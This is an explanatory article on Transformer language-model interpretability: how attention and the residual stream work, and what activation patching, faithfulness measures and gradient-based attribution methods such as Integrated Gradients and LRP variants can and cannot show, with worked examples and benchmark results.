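# What gradient attribution, attention maps and probing show about a Transformer, and what they miss

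## How a Transformer processes a sequence, and three questions one can ask about it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most of today's large language models are Transformers, or hybrids that contain Transformer layers. Anyone with access to such a network can inspect every number it computes, but there are billions of them, and listing them doesn't explain the output. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, therefore use methods that condense these numbers. Gradient attribution scores the input words by their influence on the output. Attention maps show which positions in the text a layer reads from. Probing classifiers are small models trained to predict some property of the text from the network's internal state. How much any of these methods can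 establish depends on how the network gets from one internal state to the next, so this section describes the architecture first.

### From tokens to logits

A competent model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To keep the example simple, we treat each word as one token, though a real tokenizer might well split "Colosseum". The sequence then has four positions, with "Colosseum" at position 2 and "in" at position 4. The model replaces each token with a learned vector, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Transformer, a translation system that used vectors of 512 numbers and added a pattern of sines and cosines to each vector to mark the token's position.

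That system had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Most language models keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for this decoder-only design. A slightly simplified version follows.

Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^0$ for the embedding. Every layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original Transformer. A head multiplies hidden states by three learned matrices:

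$$q_i = W_Q h_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j^{\ell-1}, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j^{\ell-1}$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the position that does the reading. The key $k_j$ and the value vector $v_j$ belong to a position that it may read from. How well the query matches each key determines the attention weight $a_{ij}$, the share with which position $i$ reads from position $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

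This function is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because a mask removes all later positions, so "in" can receive information from "Colosseum" but not the other way around. Each key has $d_k$ entries. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are close to zero.

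Some made-up numbers show the effect. If the scaled scores at "in" are 0, 3, 0 and 1 for the four positions, the attention weights come to 0.04, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.11, and the head reads mostly from "Colosseum". It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Most papers write this compactly, for all positions at once and before the multiplication by $W_O$, as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})V$. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an attention head does two separable things. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions it reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes on.

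The feed-forward block works on each position by itself, with the same weights at every position:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\mathrm{in}}x)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. This block processes each position separately, so only the attention heads move information from one word to another.

Both blocks add their output to what is already there:

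$$\bar h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{head}_i, \qquad h_i^{\ell} = \bar h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}(\bar h_i^{\ell})$$

Real models also rescale the vector before each block, which these equations leave out. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers at that position, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

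After the last layer $L$, a matrix $U$ turns the hidden state into logits, $o_i = U h_i^L$, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, "Rome" should have the highest logit at position 4. Because $h_4^L$ is a sum, that logit is also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues split into the direct contributions of every head, every feed-forward block and the original embedding.

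To produce longer text, the model picks a token from the probabilities, appends it as position 5 and runs again. Because of the mask, a new token changes nothing at earlier positions, so the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache and computes only the new position.

### The recurrent alternative

Before the Transformer, the usual network for text was recurrent. It has a single state, which it updates once for each input:

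$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), for instance, the state has 1,000 units. Each unit's new value is a weighted average of its old value and a new candidate value, with the weights set by a gate between 0 and 1. After the last word of a phrase, the network computes its representation of the whole phrase from the final state.

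For "The Colosseum is in", a recurrent network computes four states in order, and information about "Colosseum" must pass through two more updates before it can affect the prediction. In a Transformer, an attention head at position 4 reads directly from position 2. A recurrent layer therefore needs a number of sequential operations proportional to the sequence length $n$, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number.

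However, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a decoder-only Transformer is itself a recurrent network with an unlimited hidden state. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes generation in the same recurrent form, $(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is now the entire key-value cache and $o_t$ is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next token. The cache still grows with every token and keeps its old entries unchanged, whereas a fixed-size state has to alter what it holds to make room for new input. Some of this growth may be unnecessary, since Oren and colleagues capped the cache and came close to the full model's results, in some cases with an eighth of the original size.

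Many current models combine the two designs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examined Qwen3.5 models that have three layers with a fixed-size recurrent state for every layer of ordinary attention. The Granite-4.0-H models have only four attention layers out of 40.

### What "time step" can mean

In a recurrent network, "time step" is unambiguous because the $t$-th input coincides with the $t$-th update of the state. In a Transformer the two do not coincide, and people use the phrase for at least three things.

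It may mean a position, the index $i$. This is the closest match to the recurrent usage, since the same weights apply at every position. But when a Transformer processes a prompt, each layer processes all positions at once. "Colosseum" comes before "in" in the sentence, and the mask preserves that order, but the computer does not finish with "Colosseum" before it starts on "in".

It may mean a layer, indexed by $\ell$. The layers are computed in order, because layer 6 needs the output of layer 5. But each layer has its own weights, so going up through the layers does not apply one rule $g$ repeatedly. The number of steps is also fixed in advance, at 12 for the small version of GPT-2 and 96 for GPT-3, regardless of how long or hard the text is.

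Or it may mean a generated token: one complete pass through all the layers at the newest position, followed by the choice of a word. This is where a Transformer has a loop, and the loop is narrow. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, distinguish two channels:

$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \ \ (j \ge i), \qquad\qquad h_i^{L} \to o_i \to \text{token}_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

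Attention moves information only from lower layers to higher ones. The hidden state at "Colosseum" after layer 5 can affect "in" from layer 6 onwards, but nothing at layer 5 or below. Information can return to lower layers only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. A result that first appears in layer 30 can therefore reach layer 3 of the next position only as far as that token reveals it.

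An experiment by Tirosh and colleagues shows that the three kinds of step are not interchangeable. They trained two-layer networks to track the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, where each result depends on the one before. A standard Transformer could track up to six rearrangements but performed at chance from twelve on, even with eight times the training. Another two-layer network, which fed its output distribution back in at each position and learned to do so sequentially, solved every length in the training range, up to sixteen. Its chain of computation grew with each position, whereas the standard Transformer had more positions to process in a longer series but no more layers to process them with.

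A claim about how a Transformer's state changes "over time" may therefore be about the states $h_1^{\ell}, h_2^{\ell}, \dots$ across the positions in a sentence, the states $h_i^0, h_i^1, \dots$ across the layers at one position, or the cache from one generated word to the next.

### Process, intervention and faithfulness

Researchers use all three methods to try to find out how a model arrives at an output. Here, that process means the intermediate quantities the network computes, where it computes them, and the operation that produces each from earlier ones. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The network might compute $x+y$ at some internal location and then add $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate quantity would be 3 and the output 6. A network that computed $y+z$ first would have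 an intermediate quantity of 5, so its process would be different even though its output would be the same for every input.

An experimenter can tell them apart by intervening, which means changing an internal quantity during a run and observing the effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the value at the suspected location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds $x+y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

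This pair of inputs would not distinguish the two orders of addition, because a location that held $y+z$ would yield 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the predictions would be 12 for $x+y$ and 15 for $y+z$. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the match to hold for all pairs of inputs before they conclude that the network computes $x+y$ at that location.

The same operation on a language model usually goes by the name of activation patching: the experimenter replaces a hidden state with the one recorded on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the Colosseum prompt as their example. The procedure takes two prompts and, as *PatchLens* (2026) counts them, three runs:

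1. Run "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris", and save the hidden states.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen position and layer overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".

Some of the results follow from the architecture alone. Overwriting the embedding at position 2 turns the prompt into the Louvre prompt, so the output is "Paris". A patch at the same position after the last layer cannot have any effect, because no later computation uses that state. At position 4, patching the embedding does nothing, because the embedding of "in" is the same in both prompts, but a patch after the last layer is certain to yield "Paris". The experiment is informative about the layers in between, where the patch stops working at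 "Colosseum" and starts working at "in" because information about the landmark moves from the first position to the second. It traces only the difference between these two prompts, which is one of several limits on what interventions can show.

In a recent study of a model in real use, Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a question about one of the keys. They then replaced the output of one group of three recurrent layers at the final position with the output recorded when the question was about another key. In 99 of 100 cases the model gave the other key's value, although the prompt had not changed. Replacing the output of any other group of recurrent layers never had this effect.

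Interventions also give the word "faithful" a usable meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it. As they acknowledge, faithfulness is hard to measure under this definition because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare an interpretation against.

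One way around this is to test predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own answers, treats an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. That standard is sensible for behaviour but too weak for processes, because "the network adds the three numbers" predicts every output perfectly without specifying the order of the additions. Explanations of processes need a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how the model responds to interventions.

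Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measure it as the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. They applied this measure to the addition problem, using a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up through layer 4, the account in which the three numbers are still separate did well. At layer 11, only the account in which the sum is complete did well. In the layers between, "$x+y$ first" did better than the other two orders, probably because the mask lets the second number's position read from the first but not from the third. No partial sum fitted all the cases, though. Their full-sum account, which has no intermediate step, was perfectly faithful at every layer. Pîslar and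 colleagues rightly call such accounts trivial, since a high score means only that an explanation is right about what it covers, which may be very little.

### The three questions

Gradient attribution measures how the output responds to an input, such as how much the logit for "Rome" would change if the embedding of "Colosseum" changed slightly. An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, and for the word "in" it consists of the four weights $a_{41}$ to $a_{44}$. Probing tests what can be decoded from a state, for example whether a small model given only $h_4^{\ell}$ can learn to predict the landmark's country.

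## Gradient attribution: how an output responds to each input

Training software computes the derivative of a neural network's error with respect to every weight in one backward pass through the layers. The same procedure can compute the derivative of an output with respect to every input. Gradient attribution uses these derivatives to give each input a score. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", each word gets a score for how much it matters to the logit for "Rome". Different ways of computing the scores often give different results, mostly because they measure different things.

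### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Write $F$ for the logit of "Rome" at the last position and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. The gradient for that token is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if one number in the embedding changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, starting at the logit and multiplying by the derivative of each operation back to the embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the tokens, whereas deleting words one at a time takes a separate run for each word.

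The idea came to neural networks through image classifiers. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) traces it to a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who computed the gradient for every pixel and called the resulting picture a saliency map.

With text, the gradient has hundreds of numbers per word, which have to be condensed into one score. A common choice is the size of the gradient vector. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tried both the sum of its absolute entries and the sum of their squares. Such a score has no sign, so a high value for "Colosseum" shows that the logit is sensitive to that word, but not whether the word counts for or against "Rome". The other common choice is the gradient times the input, the dot product $g_i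 \cdot x_i$, which has a sign. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

For a linear function, the estimate is exact. Take $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the point (2, 1). The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives 6 and −2, which add up to the output, 4. A Transformer is far from linear. The method extends the slope at one point in a straight line to zero, so the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the network is close to linear in between.

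### When the output has hit a ceiling

A small function shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

A film review might contain both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone would raise a classifier's output to its maximum of 1. Both inputs are 1, so their sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. A slight change to either input leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input.

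Leave-one-out, which removes one input and compares the new output with the original, does no better than the gradient here. Removing $x_1$ leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and removing $x_2$ gives the same result, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to argue that gradients and single removals both miss inputs whose effect has saturated.

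Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a way around this called Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

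With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Integrating it along the line gives each input a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at (0, 0). This always happens, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

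$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In a language model the sum runs over every entry of every embedding, and a token's score is the total for its entries.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Rate of change of the output for a tiny change in this input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Straight-line estimate of the effect of setting this input to zero |
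| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | Actual effect of removing this input while the other stays |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | This input's share of the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0) |

All of these numbers are correct. The 0 from leave-one-out shows that deleting "superb" would not change the verdict, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words together produce the verdict. The shares show that. The methods disagree only because of the cap. At (0.4, 0.4), where the sum is still below 1, the gradient is 1 for both inputs and the other three methods give 0.4 for each.

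The shares are partly a matter of convention, however. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, and the scores are still complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because no other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. The Shapley value instead averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. It also gives 0.5 each in the capped example. But for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), again with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

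Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check on the approximation. With only five points in the capped example ($\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), the slope is 1 at two of them, so each input gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1.

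### Relevance propagation

A different family of methods changes the backward pass itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the value of the logit instead of its derivative and distributes that amount backwards, layer by layer, while trying to keep the total constant. Suppose a neuron $j$ adds up contributions $z_i w_{ij}$ from the neurons below it to get $z_j$. It then passes its relevance $R_j$ down in proportion to those contributions:

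$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron received 3 from one input and 1 from another and has a relevance of 8, it passes 6 back to the first input and 2 to the second.

*Not Just a Black Box* showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear, so on such networks it has the same problem with saturation. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this problem by passing back finite differences from a reference input. On the capped function, with zeros as the reference, it assigns 0.5 to each input, as Integrated Gradients does.

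Gradient times input double-counts in a Transformer because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weight and the value vector. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and one entry of the value vector is 5, so their product is 4. Gradient times input attributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the weight and another 4 to the value, for a total of 8, which is twice the product.

There are two established fixes. CP-LRP, as You, Zeng and colleagues call it in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), treats the attention weight as a constant, so the value gets all 4. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives 2 to each, then sends the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A word can score highly under AttnLRP because it attracted attention or directed it elsewhere, while CP-LRP scores it only through the content that the heads passed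 on. The softmax step does not preserve the total exactly. Arras and colleagues explain that a softmax produces non-zero attention weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to no input.

Arras and colleagues also proved that CP-LRP and AttnLRP are both equivalent to gradient times input on a network with modified derivatives. Their software leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks the derivative through the attention weights (for CP-LRP) or halves it at each product (for AttnLRP). It ran roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP toolbox. The proof implies that a relevance score is a linear estimate for a version of the network in which some parts can't respond to the input. Two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance scores, which can't happen with Integrated Gradients.

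### Which output, and compared with what

Attribution scores measure how much each input contributes to a chosen number, and the choice of number can change the ranking of the inputs. Suppose "in" contributes 3 to the logit for "Rome" and "Colosseum" contributes 4. But "in" makes any city likely and also contributes 3 to the logit for "Paris", whereas "Colosseum" contributes −1 to it. If the target is the difference between the two logits, "in" gets 0 and "Colosseum" gets 5. The single logit is the right target for explaining why "Rome" scored highly, and the difference is the right target for explaining why the model preferred "Rome" to "Paris". Arras and colleagues use a difference for the same reason. In "The officers that love the skater smile", they attribute the logit for "smile" minus the logit for "smiles", so that anything that only makes the verb likely, in either form, cancels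 out.

Probabilities are a third option, and they bring the ceiling back. For a token $w$ with probability $p_w$ and logit $o_w$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_w}{\partial x_i} = p_w\Big(\frac{\partial o_w}{\partial x_i} - \sum_v p_v\,\frac{\partial o_v}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

If the model already gives "Rome" a probability of 99.9%, the sum consists almost entirely of the term for "Rome" and nearly cancels the first part. Every input word then has a gradient close to zero, even if the logit for "Rome" depends strongly on that word.

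The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline in the capped example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output is 1 at both ends of the line, so there is no difference to divide between the inputs and both scores drop from 0.5 to 0. If the baseline for the Colosseum prompt is "The Louvre is in", three of the four embeddings are the same in both prompts. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for those three, so "Colosseum" gets the entire difference. That is a sensible answer to a question about landmarks, but it doesn't show that the word "in" has no influence.

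A method may use a baseline implicitly. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input compares the input with one of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input, since no word has that embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for no information. Arras and colleagues, however, left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because a user who doesn't know the right answer in advance has no criterion for choosing a baseline.

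*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) objects that zero vectors and arbitrary masks don't occur in a model's training, so its response to them reflects extrapolation and may have little to do with the role of the missing word. The authors' company, Guide Labs, trained a model called Steerling-8B to fill in masked tokens, so it learned a way to represent missing text. The company has a commercial interest in the objection, but the objection is a good one. It also applies to the points between the baseline and the input, such as half an embedding, because they don't correspond to words either.

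Another solution does without an artificial blank. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a token's absence as not knowing which token it was. For a response $r$ and a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the position, weighted by each token's probability given the rest of the prompt. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.9 after "The Colosseum is in" and 0.03 on average over everything that could fill the second position, "Colosseum" scores log 30, or about 3.4. The score for "is" should be close to zero, because its likely alternatives include words like "was", which would change little. This method uses no gradients, and it has a built-in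 comparison between the actual word and the words the model would have expected in its place.

### Checks with randomised networks

An attribution map can look convincing and still depend very little on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods for images by replacing learned weights with random ones. A classifier with random later layers no longer recognises anything, so a map that describes the trained classifier should change. According to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), their study found that maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method, did not change when they randomised the later layers.

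Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. *When Explanations Lie* traces failures of this kind to the altered backward pass. As the signal passes back through many layers, it converges to nearly the same pattern regardless of what the later layers contributed. DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers prevented this convergence, but a variant with a different rule did converge, as the theory had predicted.

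If an attribution map stays the same after some layers' weights are randomised, it can't be describing what those layers learned. A map that changes depends on those weights in some way, but it may still describe their effect incorrectly.

### An impossibility theorem and its limits

An attribution that satisfies completeness can fail to show how the output responds to small changes near the actual input. For a function of one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the actual input. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and consider two functions that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. One rises steadily, while the other climbs to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls back to 1. The attribution is 1 for both, even though a slight increase in the input would raise the output of the first function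 and lower the output of the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP both qualify. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough that a function's behaviour near the input can vary independently of its value at the baseline, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Suppose someone uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about local behaviour, such as whether the output would rise if this input increased a little. Whatever rule they use, its accuracy on the yes cases and its accuracy on the no cases add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than random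 guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, so the scores may be much more reliable for a particular trained network. It does not apply to linear models, which have the same slope everywhere, or to the plain gradient for very small changes, since the gradient measures the local slope. Nor does it apply to running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which is the obvious method for many practical questions. The theorem shows that the scores are unreliable for a question that people routinely use them to answer, though they were not designed for it. It does not show that they are wrong as shares of the difference from a baseline.

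A second theorem concerns inputs that carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that the ranking leaves no pair undecided. Their proof comes with 305 theorems checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. If two features are always equal in the training data, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another run a model that relies on the second, with identical predictions on all such data. A ranking that is faithful to each model then flips between runs, which the abstract compares to a coin toss. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over many models, but this doesn't help someone who wants to understand the one model they have.

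### Comparisons with removing words

Leave-one-out shows the actual effect of removing a word, which methods that need less computation can try to predict. You et al. tested such predictions with BERT, an older 12-layer Transformer that uses context from both directions, after fine-tuning it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They used single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDb. For every text, they masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores.

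They also ran a deletion test, which removes words one at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measures how much the prediction changes. A larger gap between the two runs means the method is better at separating important words from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDb | Deletion gap, SST | Same, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
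| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP predicts the effect of removing a word much better than AttnLRP. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, a linear approximation around the current attention scores that can be very inaccurate when removing a word changes those scores a lot. To test this, they switched off the softmax step one layer at a time, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects improved most in the middle and later layers. On whole reviews, the two methods perform almost equally well.

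Leave-one-out predicts the effect of single removals perfectly by definition, yet both kinds of relevance propagation beat it in the deletion test, by a factor of about two on IMDb. The reason may be that, as with the capped function, removing any one of many positive words from a long review changes little. Leave-one-out then gives them all low scores, although removing them together would change the prediction. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against a method that aims to share out credit. The deletion test does count against Integrated Gradients, whose deletion gap on IMDb is negative. Removing the words it ranked highest did less damage than removing the ones it ranked lowest.

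Grammar provides a different kind of test because it determines which word should matter. Arras and colleagues collected 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, and counted how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the rate was 88% for AttnLRP, 69% for LRP with constant attention weights, 37% for gradient times input and 28% for the plain gradient, compared with 24% for random scores. But on the small version of GPT-2, constant weights did slightly better than AttnLRP (74% against 71%), and on the smaller of two BERT models the plain gradient tied with AttnLRP at 78%. The order changes from one family of models to another, for reasons the researchers could not explain, so a method's success on GPT-2 is no reason to trust it on Llama. The test also assumes that the model uses the subject to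 get the verb right. This is plausible because Arras and colleagues counted only correct predictions, but a model can sometimes get the verb right from other clues in the sentence.

### Scores that rise because more words survive

Most tests of attribution on large language models remove or keep words according to their scores and measure how the output changes. The details of the procedure can change which attribution method scores best. Soft-NS, a metric that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, treats each word's score as the probability of keeping it. If a word scores 0.9, the test keeps its embedding nine times out of ten, and otherwise zeros replace it. The metric measures how close the output stays to the original, compared with zeroing every embedding. A companion metric, Soft-NC, removes words with those probabilities and gives a higher score when the output changes more.

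Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do better on Soft-NS simply because its scores let the model read more of the text. Suppose one method scores the words of a five-word review 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Both single out the same word and treat the other four alike, but the first set of scores keeps 1.3 words on average and the second keeps 3.7, so the second method will usually do better.

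This happened on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random attributions beat every established method in the comparison, so Soft-NS is not measuring faithfulness.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

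$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected share of the $m$ words, and Huang and Chan compare the methods at many values of $\pi$. Random scores now fall to last place on the corrected Soft-NS. Averaged over five datasets, they get 0.427 on one of the two models tested and 0.365 on the other, while the best methods get 0.505 and 0.467. These leads are modest and appear mainly when more than half the words are kept. On the corrected Soft-NC, the plain gradient did slightly worse than random on one model, 0.490 against 0.499. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, came first on the corrected Soft-NC for both models, but not on Soft-NS. Integrated Gradients may have been at a disadvantage because they computed it with 16 points, fewer than its inventors recommend.

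*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing the number of words. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much probability the correct answer kept. Then they zeroed the embeddings of all the other tokens instead and measured it again. The table gives the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

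| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Jantsch and colleagues propose Layer-wise Target Propagation. It takes the direction that raises the target logit and carries it backwards through a linearised network, so it is related to LRP. Integrated Gradients is clearly the best of the older methods in the table, though simple attention weights came close to it or did better.

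These results are hard to reconcile with the very poor ones for Integrated Gradients on BERT, though the difference in models may fully explain the conflict. The tests also remove words in different ways. You et al. hid tokens with the attention mask, while Jantsch et al. replaced their embeddings with zeros, which are also the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients. A method should do better when the test removes words in the same way as its baseline. The plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and removing a whole embedding is a large one. Its poor results are a reason not to use it to predict the effect of deletions, but it is still the correct local slope.

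### What a score for each input can establish

Attribution can still help researchers find problems in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. Most scores agreed with common sense, such as those linking "how many" to a numeric answer. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the name "charles" helped trigger the yes-or-no classification, a finding that researchers can then test. In a chemistry model, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to a flaw in the architecture.

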